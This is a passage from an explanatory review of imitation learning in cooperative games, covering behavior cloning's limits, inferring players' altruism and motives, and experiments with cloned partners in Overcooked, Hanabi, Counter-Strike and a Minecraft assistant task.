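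| Method | What it needs besides a log | Data or questions needed for a Nash gap of g |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | A finite C_max | At most proportional to C_max²/g² |
| MAIL-BRO | Answers from the demonstrators and a program that finds best responses | Proportional to 1/g⁴ |
| MURMAIL | Answers from the demonstrators | Proportional to 1/g⁸ |
| MAIL-WARM | Answers from the demonstrators | Proportional to 1/g² |

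Halving the tolerated gap multiplies the number of questions by 16 for MAIL-BRO, by 256 for MURMAIL and by 4 for MAIL-WARM. So if the log covers the relevant states well, cloning can need less expert data than MURMAIL, and Freihaut and colleagues found this in their experiments. When C was infinite, cloning failed and MURMAIL still worked.

The formulas describe how the number of questions grows, but they don't indicate how many are needed in practice. MAIL-WARM's full bound also contains H⁷S³A³, where H is the number of steps. For a grid with 72 states, four actions and ten steps, this term is about 240 trillion before dividing by g². In the experiments of Freihaut and colleagues on such a grid, MAIL-WARM's Nash gap fell steadily as the number of questions increased, and it needed far fewer questions than MURMAIL. The clone's Nash gap stopped improving no matter how much data was added.

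Viano and colleagues extended the approach to neural networks and tested it on Connect4, where the first player can always force a win. The demonstrations and the answers to the questions came from a program that plays perfectly. The table shows how often each learner won when playing first.

| Opponent | Cloning | Asking questions |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate best response to the learner | 0% | 21% |
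| Perfect player with a little randomness | 0% | 32% |
| With moderate randomness (middle of five levels) | 21% | 81% |
| With the most randomness | 54% | 97% |

The clone struggled even against opponents who weren't trying to exploit it. Bad play also leads to positions that two perfect players would never reach. A clone of Ana could have the same trouble with a clumsy teammate.

The program answered instantly and correctly, whereas people get tired and may not know what they would do in a situation they have never faced. Ana might say she would stop covering Ben if he took all the ammunition, but then keep covering him when he did.

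### Inferring the response from what Ana wants

If we knew Ana's goals, we might be able to work out her response without asking her. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) showed in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* that watching one fixed pair of policies may not reveal those goals well enough, however long we watch. Two sets of goals can produce the same behavior toward the partner in the log but different behavior toward another.

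Suppose a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds to it, as when a ranger sets patrol routes and a poacher chooses where to hunt. If the ranger always patrols the same routes, the poacher's choices reveal only what he prefers under those patrols. In some games, no method that learns from such observations can guarantee the ranger a nearly optimal policy with a probability above one half. The ranger can instead vary the patrols deliberately, choosing those that reveal most about the poacher's preferences. The ranger's loss from not knowing those preferences then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K after K observations, which is the fastest rate any method can achieve.

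They also object to regret as a measure because it assumes that the other players keep the same policies when one player changes policy. If Ben starts taking all the ammunition, Ana and their other teammates may change how they play for the rest of the match. Regret accounts for such reactions when the policies already include them, as Ana's does in the dilemma, but not for players who learn new policies.

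### How far the theorems apply to Ana's log

Most of these results assume that the learner sees the full state of the game and every player's actions. Ana's log has neither, which makes her responses harder to learn. Suppose Ben occasionally defects by mistake, and Ana retaliates in 5% of rounds. Because the log doesn't show Ben's moves, the imitator can learn only an average, as with the calls for help it couldn't hear, so it defects 5% of the time whatever Ben does. A constant defector would average 4.8 points per round against it, or 48 over ten rounds, almost as much as against a clone that always cooperates.

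Testing is hard for the same reason. A fixed dataset may cover only a small part of a game, so even verifying that a proposed solution is an equilibrium is generally infeasible (Nguyen and Wellman, 2026, *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*).

In other respects, the theorems are too pessimistic. They show that there is a game in which every learner fails, but Ana's game may not be that one. They also measure the damage the best possible exploiter could do, but most teammates aren't trying to exploit anyone. Even a teammate who is trying may need many matches to find a weakness.

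Regret also misses one kind of failure, because it counts only what players could gain by deviating. The unforgiving clone has a regret gap of zero because Ben can't gain by defecting against it, even though a single slip loses him 24 more points than it would with Ana. Similarly, if a clone would leave Ben lying in the yard after he is shot, he can't gain by getting shot. To detect this failure, a tester has to compare how Ben fares with the clone and with Ana after the same mishap. This difference is the first part of the decomposition by Tang and colleagues. Here it is negative, so it lowers the regret.

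Real logs should also have better coverage than logs of perfect play, because people make mistakes. If Ben defects by accident in 1% of 10,000 rounds, the log will contain about 90 examples of what Ana does next, since some games end before she can respond. Freihaut and colleagues found some support for this on the grid. When the demonstrations came from a mixture of several equilibria, they covered more states and the clone's Nash gap was smaller, though it didn't disappear. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr also suggest adding recordings of poor play to improve coverage.

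This is a reason to be careful with expert-only collections, such as the professional Counter-Strike footage. Professionals probably blunder and abandon each other less often than ordinary players do, so their matches may contain fewer examples of how a good teammate responds when someone lets the team down. Adding beginners' matches would help, but the imitator might also learn to play like a beginner unless the training data distinguishes mistakes from the responses to them.

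Accidents are also an imperfect substitute for deliberate cheating. Ana may forgive Ben for picking up her ammunition by mistake but refuse to cover him if he keeps doing it on purpose. An imitator trained on a log full of honest mistakes would then learn to forgive as she does, but not to refuse cover to a player who cheats repeatedly.

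## What conduct in a log reveals about concern for others

A developer who knew why Ana helps Ben could better predict whether she would keep helping him after he cheated her. Suppose she gives him a medical kit in the middle of a match. Giving it away costs her 2 points of expected score and gains him 6. Let w be the value she puts on a point for Ben, measured in points for herself. If she expects nothing back, the gift makes sense only if

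6w ≥ 2, or w ≥ 1/3

So she values his gain at one third of her own or more. But suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that he will later do her a favor worth 3 points. The expected return is 2.4 points, which is more than the kit cost her, so pure self-interest explains the gift. The condition becomes

6w + 2.4 ≥ 2, or w ≥ −0.07

and she would meet it even if she slightly disliked him.

A player may give Ben a gift because she cares about him or because she expects a favor in return. The log contains the same gift in both cases and rarely shows what she expected. What Ben does later in the match doesn't settle the question, because she may have been surprised by a favor he did her or have counted on one that never came.

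People can infer a good deal about how much someone cares about them from that person's choices, if they know what the person gave up each time and nobody can return the favor. Quillien, Tooby and Cosmides tested this on 200 people in *Rational inferences about social valuation* (2023). Each participant saw a partner choose twice between money for the partner and money for the participant, and then predicted five more of the partner's choices. A partner who gives up $12 so that you get $31 values a dollar for you at least as much as 39 cents for themselves. Giving up $27 so that you get $30 raises that minimum to 90 cents. Participants' predictions matched those of a statistically ideal observer. Participants were also angrier at partners whose choices implied less concern for them, even when the total payoffs were the same.

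The participants knew that the partners were computer-generated and the money was imaginary. The bigger difference from Ana's log is that every choice in the experiment listed both amounts.

### Five motives for one gift

Self-interest and concern for Ben can each take several forms. The table lists five motives that would lead Ana to give the same gift and, for each one, a change in circumstances that should stop her from giving if it were her only motive.

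| Motive | Why Ana gives Ben the kit | Change that should stop her |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism | She wants him to do well | He already has all the kits he can use |
| Reciprocity | She expects a favor or owes him one | He has never helped her and is about to leave the game for good |
| Reputation | She wants other players to think well of her | Nobody else can find out about the gift |
| Fear of sanction | Refusing would get her punished | Neither Ben nor anyone else can punish her |
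| Convention | Players in her group always share kits | She joins a group that doesn't share them |

Some of these changes affect more than one motive. For example, a useless kit wouldn't earn much gratitude, so Ana might also keep it if she were hoping for a favor. The best evidence of altruism would be that she still gave Ben the kit when the last four changes were made together, but stopped when he no longer needed it.

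Suppose a tester thinks Ana is equally likely to give Ben things out of altruism or in hope of a return favor. Ordinary gifts leave the odds even, since both motives would produce them equally often. Then Ben announces that he is leaving for good, and Ana still gives him a kit. If an altruist would do this 90% of the time and a player hoping for a favor only 10% of the time, this one gift moves the odds to nine to one in favor of altruism. A log may contain a few such moments, but they help only if it also shows that Ana heard the announcement. Players who would punish her for refusing are harder to detect, because if the threat of punishment keeps her from refusing, the log records no punishment.

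Experimenters can create the changes they need. In *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2023) had 300 people play three one-minute rounds of a simplified Overcooked, a cooking game, with a computer-controlled partner. In the first and third rounds, the partner had to walk farther for onions. The player could help by putting onions on a counter between the two kitchens, but this took time away from their own cooking. In the second round, the player and partner swapped sides, and a randomly chosen half of the players had a partner who shared onions.

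In the third round, the players who had received help shared more than they had in the first, while the others shared about as much as before. Some of this generosity was therefore a response to earlier help, but someone who saw only the third round's recording could easily mistake it for unconditional kindness.

*Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* describes a similar approach for traffic. Participants deliver pizza in virtual reality and can exploit cautious self-driving cars by stepping out in front of them. The researchers vary the type of vehicle, the urgency of the delivery and the kind of social control, including other people's behavior and formal enforcement. This lets them separate fear of punishment from conformity, two motives that a log from an ordinary street would probably mix together.

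### Estimating a driver's concern from the road

Inverse reinforcement learning can include concern for others by adding a weight on the partner's reward. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, did this for drivers. They used social value orientation, a measure from psychology that expresses the weight as an angle φ. A driver tries to maximize

cos φ × (own reward) + sin φ × (other driver's reward)

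At 0° drivers care only about themselves, at 45° they weigh both rewards equally, and at 90° they care only about the other driver. At −45° they are competitive and try to get a larger reward than the other driver. Ana's weight of one third corresponds to about 18°.

The researchers first used recordings from a Los Angeles highway, US 101, to learn what drivers value, such as making progress and keeping their distance from other cars. For each possible angle, they then calculated how two cars would move if each driver made the best response to the other. Their estimate was the angle whose predicted path came closest to the driver's real path, and they updated it as the cars moved.

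The test covered 92 merges. The baseline model treated other cars as moving obstacles that stay in their lanes, and its error was set to 1. Modeling the drivers as selfish players who respond to each other reduced the error to 0.947. Giving each driver the best constant angle reduced it to 0.821, and letting the angle change during the merge reduced it to 0.753.

The angle clearly helps predict what drivers do, but it is weaker evidence of how much they care about others. In one merge, the driver in the main lane started selfish by this measure, became more prosocial while dropping back to let the other car in, and turned selfish again after closing the gap. The driver's concern for a stranger probably didn't rise and fall within a few seconds. The driver may have dropped back to avoid a crash, for example. If a model with an adjustable angle had a slightly wrong estimate of the driver's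 own reward, that would look like kindness in its results.

Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers they merged in front of. Many people presumably play both roles at different times, so the difference may come more from the situation than from the person.

The angle can be estimated only while the cars affect each other, so most of a recording provides no evidence about it. In a simulated merge with an altruistic driver at 80°, the estimate was poor before the merge, became accurate during it, and drifted away from the true value afterwards.

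### Recognizing help and hindrance

A weight on someone else's reward can also explain how people recognize help. In *Help or Hinder*, Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009) showed 20 adults short animations of a large and a small figure in a maze that contained a flower and a tree. The large figure could push the small one and, in some scenes, move a boulder. Participants judged whether the large figure was heading for the flower, heading for the tree, helping the small figure or hindering it.

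The researchers' model gives a social figure this reward:

ρ × (expected reward of the other figure) − (cost of its own action)

A figure with a positive ρ is a helper, and one with a negative ρ is a hinderer. The model calculates how likely the observed movements would be under each possible goal, then uses Bayes' rule to turn those likelihoods into probabilities for the goals. It infers both figures' goals together, so no one has to specify the small figure's goal in advance.

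The researchers compared the goal-based model with one that relied on ten visual cues, such as the distance between the figures. The goal-based model's correlation with people's judgments was 0.86 for helping and 0.81 for hindering, against 0.67 and 0.66 for the cue-based model. The cue-based model's correlation was only 0.42 when the researchers fitted it to scenes without a moving boulder and tested it on scenes with one.

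Inferring goals has an advantage over copying acts because acts that look different can serve the same goal. Pushing someone forward, clearing a path and stepping aside can all be ways to help. A system that has learned only what help usually looks like may fail to recognize it in another form.

However, the experiment doesn't show that the model can identify a motive. The figures had no real motives, so the researchers could compare the model's answers only with people's impressions. Neither the model nor the participants had the option "helping in order to get something back". A system limited to those four options will classify Ana's gift as help whether or not she expects a favor in return.

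### Different goals that fit the same log

Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how little one pattern of cooperation can reveal about the players' goals. They used the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Suppose Ana and Ben always hunt the stag. If they are in equilibrium, neither would gain by switching to the hare alone, but the log says nothing more about their rewards. Both of these sets of rewards, from the paper's example, fit it:

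| What they hunt | First set (Ana, Ben) | Second set (Ana, Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| Both hunt the stag | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Ana the stag, Ben the hare | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Ana the hare, Ben the stag | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Both hunt the hare | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In the first set, Ana would lose 2 points by leaving Ben for a hare. In the second, she would lose nothing, but Ben would lose 3. A system that inferred the second set from the log and then acted for Ana would have no reason to stay with him.

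Some randomness in the players' choices helps the learner. In another version of the example, one hunter chooses the stag 78% of the time and the other 89%. If the learner knows how random each of them is and that the game is symmetric, it can work out that hunting the stag is worth about 3 points more than hunting the hare when the other player hunts the stag, and about 1 point less when the other player hunts the hare. But these are only differences between a player's own options. If Ben received 10 extra points whenever Ana hunted the stag, whatever he did himself, his choices in this game would stay the same. They show which of his own options he prefers but not how much her choice helps him, which someone trying to help him would need to know.

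Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, found a way around part of this problem. In their model of a two-player game, Ana's total reward is

(her own reward) + λ × (Ben's own reward)

where λ is her level of altruism. Suppose they work in a kitchen and she keeps bringing him ingredients. She may want him to succeed, or she may simply like carrying ingredients. If she also works with Cara, who has no use for them, and stops carrying them, the second explanation looks less likely.

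Villin and Dimitrakakis proved that the learner can recover each player's altruism exactly, and each player's own rewards up to a constant, if it sees each player in two groups that change the course of the game differently enough. The proof assumes that the players' choices are in equilibrium with a known amount of randomness. With only one group, the players' own rewards can remain ambiguous even if the learner knows everyone's altruism.

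The researchers tested the idea with three simulated chefs who worked in pairs and were all indifferent or slightly hostile to each other. The learner had to infer what each chef wanted, then replace one of them with an AI partner whose altruism they could set. On a scale where random guessing scores 1, the error in the inferred altruism was 0.008 when the learner saw all three pairs and 0.076 when it saw the same amount of data from one pair. The error in how well the remaining chef did was 0.025 with three pairs and 0.330 with one.

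An earlier method that used data from only one pair had a larger error, 0.450, in how well the remaining chef did. Making the AI partner more altruistic didn't help the chef and sometimes made the chef do worse, because the partner was acting on a mistaken idea of what the chef wanted.

Ana's log probably includes many teammates, which resembles seeing her in several groups. But the method also needs the full state of the game and everyone's actions. It assumes that the players know what the others want, and that each player is equally altruistic toward everyone, which rules out reciprocity. If Ana helps Ben because he returns favors and ignores Cara because she doesn't, the model cannot represent the reason.

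### How much the help was worth to Ben

To calculate w, we had to know that the kit was worth 6 points to Ben. If he was barely hurt and it was worth only 1 point, giving it to him for nothing would mean Ana valued his gain at twice her own. If it saved him from dying and was worth 12, a weight of one sixth would be enough to explain the gift.

Her log gives only a rough idea of the gift's value to him. Her screen may show his health but not how many kits he has left, what he planned to do next, or what happened to him after they separated. He may also have wanted to manage without her help. The clearest signs of what he thought of the gift may be in his voice, which most logs leave out, or in whether he plays with her again next week.

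A learner that can't see a partner's welfare has to rely on something visible instead. When Oliveira and colleagues applied inverse reinforcement learning to the cooking game, the inferred rewards assigned value to having an onion on the shared counter and to the partner holding an onion. Both usually accompany helping, but a system that only valued onions on the counter would keep putting them there after the partner had left. The researchers tried the inferred rewards in six new kitchen layouts and report that the altruism generalized. A stricter test would keep the kitchen the same and give the partner plenty of onions, to see whether the system stopped supplying them.

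The inferred values also describe groups better than individuals. Latino participants shared 0.24 onions per soup in the first round, compared with 0.14 for White participants, and the counter onion had a higher value in the rewards inferred from Latino participants. Yet gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8% of the variation in sharing.

Some researchers avoid inferring the partner's goals. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021) trains agents with purely altruistic objectives, and describes an earlier helper that tried to maximize a simulated person's empowerment, meaning their capacity to affect their surroundings. Maximizing empowerment is sensible when nobody knows what the person wants, since most goals are easier to reach with more options. But if Ben wants to hold one room until the match ends, opening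 more doors gives him more places to go and makes the room harder to defend.

### Selfish and hostile players in the data

Large collections of logs also record people who take all the ammunition or shoot players who have offered to cooperate. Behavior cloning treats their actions as correct answers, just as it does Ana's.

In Arc Raiders, a shooter released in 2025, players search for supplies among hostile machines and can either cooperate with strangers or kill them and take what they have collected. According to PC Gamer's *About 30% of Arc Raiders players focus on PvE*, roughly 30% of players focus on cooperating, another 30% focus on fighting other players, and 40% do both. 80 Level's *ARC Raiders Players Are Choosing Cooperation over Conflict* reports that about one player in five has never eliminated another player and half have done so fewer than ten times. The game's developers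 were surprised by how peaceful it was. But PC Gamer's *Over half of Arc Raiders players on Steam have barely engaged with PvP* shows that within about two weeks of release, 81% of players on Steam had knocked out at least one other player.

These figures concern other players in general, so they don't measure how often people help or abuse their own teammates. In GamesRadar+'s *Arc Raiders players down each other a surprisingly low amount*, one of the developers said that playing in a squad is quite different from playing alone.

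The game also shows that players can have motives a recording doesn't capture. 404 Media's *Arc Raiders ‘Watchlist’ Names and Shames Backstabbing Players* (December 2025) described a website where people could report players who had betrayed them. Its creator soon replaced the real reports with invented ones after being accused of exposing people's identities. While the real reports were up, a player might have spared a stranger out of kindness or to stay off the list, and the footage would look the same either way.

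Suppose half the players in a collection always share ammunition and half never do. An imitator that copies the overall frequencies would share half the time, which none of the players do. One that also takes its own recent actions as input might do worse, because once it has kept everything for itself, its history looks like a selfish player's and its most likely next action is to keep everything again.

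Developers could remove the hostile players, but they would also lose examples of how decent players respond to them. The kitchen experiment suggests another option. Its demonstrators were all indifferent or hostile, yet the learner could build a helpful partner because it had inferred what each chef wanted, and the researchers chose how much weight to give those wants. If this worked outside small simulations, developers would need logs that show what people want more than logs of people being kind.

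### Whether the motive matters

Ben can reasonably say that he doesn't care why his teammate covers him, as long as it does so every time. Testers can also observe conduct but can only infer motives. Schwarting and colleagues similarly define socially compliant driving as behaving predictably toward others, and they infer drivers' goals mainly to predict and imitate what people do. This view also has some theoretical support. Qi, Wang and Powell note that in games where both players have perfect information, a simple strategy of returning like for like can't be beaten, and working out how much the other player cares adds no benefit.

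But they go on to study games in which one player knows more than the other, which is closer to Ana and Ben's situation. Quillien and colleagues argue that past benefits can be a poor guide to future ones when circumstances change. Someone who didn't help you while they were ill may well help once they recover. The five motives for Ana's gift lead to different behavior once Ben is leaving the game or nobody is watching, and no record of ordinary matches can guarantee what an imitator will do then.

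*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines the problem of aligning a robot with a person as a game in which both are rewarded according to the person's reward function, which the robot doesn't know at first. The robot has to serve the person's goals, and it could fail at that even if it copied their actions perfectly. Assistants that infer a user's goal follow the same idea. The paper also proves that acting as if alone is generally not the person's best strategy in such a game, because acting in ways that teach the robot can lead to a higher reward. Ana was trying to win her matches, so we can probably learn less about what she values from her log than from a deliberate demonstration.

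An imitator can copy Ana's behavior without copying her motive. If she helps Ben because she expects favors, her clone may help him without expecting anything, since favors aren't part of its training loss. It could then be kinder than she is and keep helping him when he can't repay it. But if she helps only regular teammates and the log shows who they are, the clone may learn to ignore strangers as she does. The outcome depends on the cues in the log and how the network generalizes from them.

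A tester can investigate this without deciding whether a machine can really care. In the partner-change test, the tester would vary Ben's need for the kit while keeping his ability to return the favor the same, and then do the reverse. The tester should also block the usual way of helping, for example by giving the imitator no kit but letting it lead Ben to one. An imitator that had learned only to hand over kits would do nothing for Ben, while one whose goal included his recovery would have a reason to lead him there.

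## How imitators have performed with partners

Researchers have tested imitators with partners in a cooking game, a card game, a shooter and a building game. None of these experiments was designed to separate the four causes of failure: missing information, neglected cues, unrecorded partner responses and unrecorded demonstrator responses. But the imitators received different information and had different partners, which helps narrow down why each one did well or badly.

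### Clones in a shared kitchen

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. This version has since become a standard test of teamwork between people and machines. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it. Each delivery earns the pair 20 points.

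The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They split each game into two records, one of each player's actions, and trained clones on them. At every step, a clone received the relative positions of the other cook, the nearest onion, the nearest pot and so on, rather than one cook's view of the kitchen. It received nothing about earlier steps.

For each kitchen, one clone served as the imitator and another, trained on different games, took the place of a human partner. The researchers also paired this substitute human with agents that had learned from rewards. Some of these agents had trained by self-play, practicing with copies of themselves, and others had practiced with a clone. The imitator usually scored better than the self-play agents and worse than those that had practiced with a clone.

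The self-play agents had developed habits that people don't share. In one kitchen they used only the upper of two pots, so they stood waiting for soup there while the human filled the lower one. In a ring-shaped kitchen they would only go around in one direction, and they kept bumping into the human until the human gave way. A clone's training data at least includes people using both pots and walking in both directions.

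But the clones sometimes got stuck too, for example by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers had to add a rule that made a clone act at random after three steps in the same place. Two people who meet in a narrow passage soon find a way past each other, so their games probably contain few long standoffs to learn from. Missing information may also be part of the problem, because a clone without a memory can't tell its first collision from its tenth. The researchers had also discarded very poor games, roughly those in which a pair scored less than one person could have alone. This may have removed examples of how people recover when coordination breaks down.

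Sixty people then played with the reward-trained agents. The agents that had practiced with a clone did better overall than the self-play agents, but by a smaller margin than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits, which a cloned partner can't do. They didn't test the clone itself with people.

Researchers in this area still use clones in place of humans. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) did so in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* before testing six agents with 73 people. All six agents had learned from rewards, and the best one had practiced with many partners in many kitchens.

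### Remembering earlier games with a partner

Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *CooT*, tested a clone with people and also asked whether an imitator does better if it can see its earlier games with the same partner. They created 36 partners with different habits, such as staying put or avoiding the dishes, and trained a computer agent to play as well as possible with each one. These agents were the demonstrators.

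A plain clone used only the current state of the kitchen, and a recurrent clone also used the history of the current game. The researchers' own model, CooT, could use five earlier games with the same partner. CooT is also an imitator, since it learned by predicting the demonstrators' actions. For comparison, the researchers included Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), which uses rewards to train one agent to work with a varied set of partners.

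Each imitator then played 50 games in a row with each of 10 to 15 unfamiliar partners. The table shows the average points per game.

| Kitchen | Plain clone | Recurrent clone | HSP | CooT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooks on separate sides, plates on one side only | 99 | 94 | 55 | 102 |
| Two nearly self-contained workspaces | 109 | 106 | 134 | 129 |
| Small ring | 26 | 28 | 41 | 38 |
| Small ring with several recipes | 9 | 22 | 29 | 46 |
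| Narrow paths around a long counter | 11 | 15 | 21 | 28 |
| Average | 51 | 53 | 56 | 69 |

The clones did well where the cooks had separate areas and badly where the cooks could get in each other's way. The kitchen in the first row still requires teamwork, because only one cook can reach the plates. Even the plain clone scored far more than HSP there. The plain clone also did better than HSP in a simplified football game with two teammates, averaging 1.97 goals to HSP's 1.46, while CooT averaged 2.50.

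The best explanation for the clones' low scores in the crowded kitchens is that they lacked information about their partners. Each demonstrator had adapted to one partner, but a single moment doesn't show which partner it is. A cook who never fetches dishes looks like any other cook until someone needs a dish. The plain clone therefore learned a mixture of 36 demonstrators' responses. Ana's log has the same gap if she learned Ben's reloading time from thirty earlier crossings and the imitator sees only the latest one.

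CooT also had a different kind of network, so its lead over the clones doesn't come only from the earlier games. But its scores rose over the first 15 games with a new partner while the network stayed the same, so it must have been using what it saw of that partner. When the researchers switched partners without warning, it needed at most six games to recover. Giving it more than five earlier games lowered its score, possibly because the oldest ones no longer reflected how the partner was playing.

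Scores also depended on the variety of partners in the recordings. Training on 12 partners instead of 36 cut the plain clone's score by 41.5% and CooT's by 24%.

Thirty-six people then played in the small ring kitchen. The plain clone averaged 51 points with them, about twice its score with the computer partners, probably because people adapted to it. It also outscored HSP, which averaged 40.5. Yet people gave the clone the lowest rating for collaboration, 2.0 against 2.7 for HSP and 4.0 for CooT. A team's score doesn't show which member is adapting, so a developer who looked only at points would have preferred the clone to HSP.

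### A good predictor that plays badly

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which you can see everyone's cards except your own. The players try to build five colored stacks in order, for a maximum of 25 points. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use up a token to tell a teammate which of their cards have a certain color or number. If the team plays three wrong cards, the game ends and the score is zero. Good players rely on conventions, so a hint often means more than its literal content.

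For *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) collected 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from a website whose players share a set of conventions. They released 1,858 of the two-player games and 1,221 of the three-player games for other researchers to learn from. To train a model to imitate the players, they split each game into one record per player, containing only what that player saw and did.

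This game's recordings resemble Ana's log more than any others in these experiments do. But they include every hint, because hints are moves in the game, whereas Ana's log leaves out Ben's voice. They don't show the player's own cards, which the player couldn't see either. The clone therefore has nearly everything the demonstrator had, though a regular player might also know a partner's strength from earlier games.

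Even so, the clone trained on the released games was the worst partner in the challenge. It played with networks trained on the full collection and then refined through practice that kept them close to human play. The table shows some of the two-player results, and its last column measures how badly each agent predicted people's moves, using the same kind of loss as behavior cloning, so lower is better.

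| Agent | Average score | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | 2.1 | 0.86 |
| Self-play agent | 10.2 | 12.60 |
| Agent that practiced with a clone | 19.4 | 10.82 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 21.0 | 1.33 |
| The human-like networks themselves | 22.8 | 0.54 |

Among the agents that used only the released games or no human data, the clone best predicted what people would do, but it scored zero in at least half of its games. Off-Belief Learning, which used no human games, trains agents to play without relying on arbitrary conventions, so people don't need to know a private code to understand them.

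Hanabi's scoring makes the clone look worse than its individual moves, because three wrong plays reduce the team's score to zero. A two-player game lasts about 65 turns. If each turn had an independent 1% chance of a wrong play, the team would score zero in about 3% of games. With a 5% chance, it would score zero in about 64% of them.

The recordings also contain few examples of play going badly. The average score in the released two-player games is 23, and the lowest is 13. Even the full collection has no score of zero, so it includes no games that a team lost by making three mistakes. A clone that has already made two mistakes is in a position that its demonstrators probably seldom reached. Its partner may also misread its next hint, because players who follow the conventions assume that each other's hints make sense. The clone then has to handle an unfamiliar position and an unfamiliar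 response from its partner at the same time.

More data helped a lot. Two clones trained on the full two-player collection scored 19 or 20 points when paired with copies of themselves, and scored zero in 11% and 18% of games. They had the same one-player view as the weaker clone, so that view can't have been the weaker clone's main problem, although playing with a copy is easier than playing with someone else. The three-player clones, trained on less than half as many games, still scored zero in 66% and 76% of games.

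The clones trained on the full collection had learned the conventions. Teams of two three-player clones and one of the human-like networks tended to coordinate very well or fail completely. Their median score was at least 17 in every combination, but many games ended in zero, which made the average much lower.

### Bots that shoot alone and bots that move together

In a shooter, an imitator can play well without cooperating. Pearce and Zhu (2021), in *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning*, trained an agent to play Counter-Strike: Global Offensive from the screen image. They spectated 95 hours of public matches and inferred what the players had pressed from changes in variables such as position and ammunition. They then trained the agent further on about three hours of play by one strong player.

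The agent saw a small picture from the middle of the screen, without the radar, and had no sound, so the strong player muted the game and covered the radar while recording. Similarly, instead of adding Ana's missing cues to the log, a developer can take them away from her, so that she acts on roughly what the imitator will see. But the imitator would then learn how she plays without Ben's voice, and she may well coordinate worse without it.

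The agent played deathmatch, a mode where players score by killing enemies and rejoin the game after dying. There are two teams, but nobody needs a teammate's help. Against the game's medium-difficulty bots, the agent averaged 3.7 kills per minute, while a casual gamer averaged 3.5 and one of the bots 2.4. Against people, the agent averaged 1.4, compared with 1.6 for the casual gamer.

The agent reliably distinguished teammates from enemies, but it didn't infer where enemies were from the direction in which its teammates fired. Some of those shots must have been visible on the screen, so the agent may have neglected a cue in the recordings, although the cue would have been much clearer if it could have heard the gunfire. Deathmatch also gives a learner little reason to watch its teammates. The experiment doesn't show how the same method would do with recordings of real team play.

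*Learning to Move Like Professional Counter-Strike Players* (Durst, Xie and colleagues, 2024) used 123 hours of professional matches in which teamwork matters. The recordings cover the part of each round after one team has planted a bomb, when the other team has up to 40 seconds to defuse it. The model received the positions of all ten players, who was alive, where the bomb was and how much time was left. No player in the recordings knew that much, since walls hide most of the enemies. The model chose every player's movements, and hand-written rules controlled aiming and shooting.

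The researchers ran rounds with bots in every position, so each bot's teammates were controlled by the same model. They then counted two kinds of formation. In flanking, attackers approach from different directions. In spreading, defenders cover different directions while staying close enough to regroup. The table shows how far each bot's counts typically were from the professionals'.

| Bot | Error in flanking | Error in spreading |
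|---|---|---|
| Imitation-trained model | 27% | 13% |
| Rules written by a skilled player | 55% | 42% |
| The game's own bots | 58% | 87% |

The imitator clearly came closest to the professionals, who had learned these formations through long practice. But the counts measure only whether players were in the right places at the same time. Two attackers who each took a commonly used route to the bomb could form a flank without responding to each other, just as Ana and Ben could both run from the same grenade.

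Another test gives some evidence that the bots did respond to other players. The researchers blocked the connections through which information about one player could affect the model's choice for another. The bots' positions on the map and the places from which they scored kills then matched the professionals' less well. For positions, the distance between the two patterns rose from 8.2 to 10.3. However, the test didn't separate teammates from enemies, and these measures don't count flanks.

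Fifteen people, from beginners to experts, watched eight rounds from above and ranked the bots and the professionals by how human their movement looked. The professionals ranked highest. The imitator's rating was between 16% and 59% higher than those of the other bots. The experts noticed that it could "trade", which means killing an enemy who is fighting a teammate. But they complained that it was sometimes too aggressive when trading and too passive when a teammate was attacking and needed support.

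That passivity could have several causes. Professionals talk to each other throughout a round, but the recordings don't include what they said. The researchers gave the model rough estimates of the team's strategy, but it couldn't learn from these that a teammate had just called for help. The model may also have copied caution that made sense elsewhere. Its players often stayed alive for the full 40 seconds, which the researchers attribute to a conservative strategy that was common in the training matches but absent from the test rounds. If professionals were holding back for reasons that weren't in the model's input, the model would have learned to hold back even when those reasons didn't apply.

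The experts also saw bots jitter back and forth and check areas they had already cleared, as one would expect from players with no memory. The researchers had deliberately left past states out of the input to stop the model from repeating its previous movements. When they included past states, the error rose from 8.2 to 11.8 for map positions and from 4.9 to 7.7 for how long players survived. Only the number of shots per kill became more human. Leaving out past states therefore improved the bots overall, but it also removed the memory that a good teammate needs.

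Experts also played with and against the bots, but they were too absorbed in the game to judge how anyone else was moving. The study therefore shows how the bots looked to spectators but not what they were like as teammates.

### An assistant that can't see the plan

The imitators so far had the same kind of role as their demonstrators, but an assistant has to do something different from the person it helps. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) studied this in *AssistanceZero*, using a version of Minecraft in which a person builds a house from a blueprint and an assistant tries to help without seeing the blueprint.

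The researchers recorded five people in 18 building sessions. In half of the sessions, an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint. The researchers trained a model to imitate the builders and used it to generate 10,000 more sessions. They then removed the blueprint from the data and trained a new network to predict the builder's actions. Finally, they fine-tuned this network on the sessions with the human assistant so that it would learn to act like an assistant.

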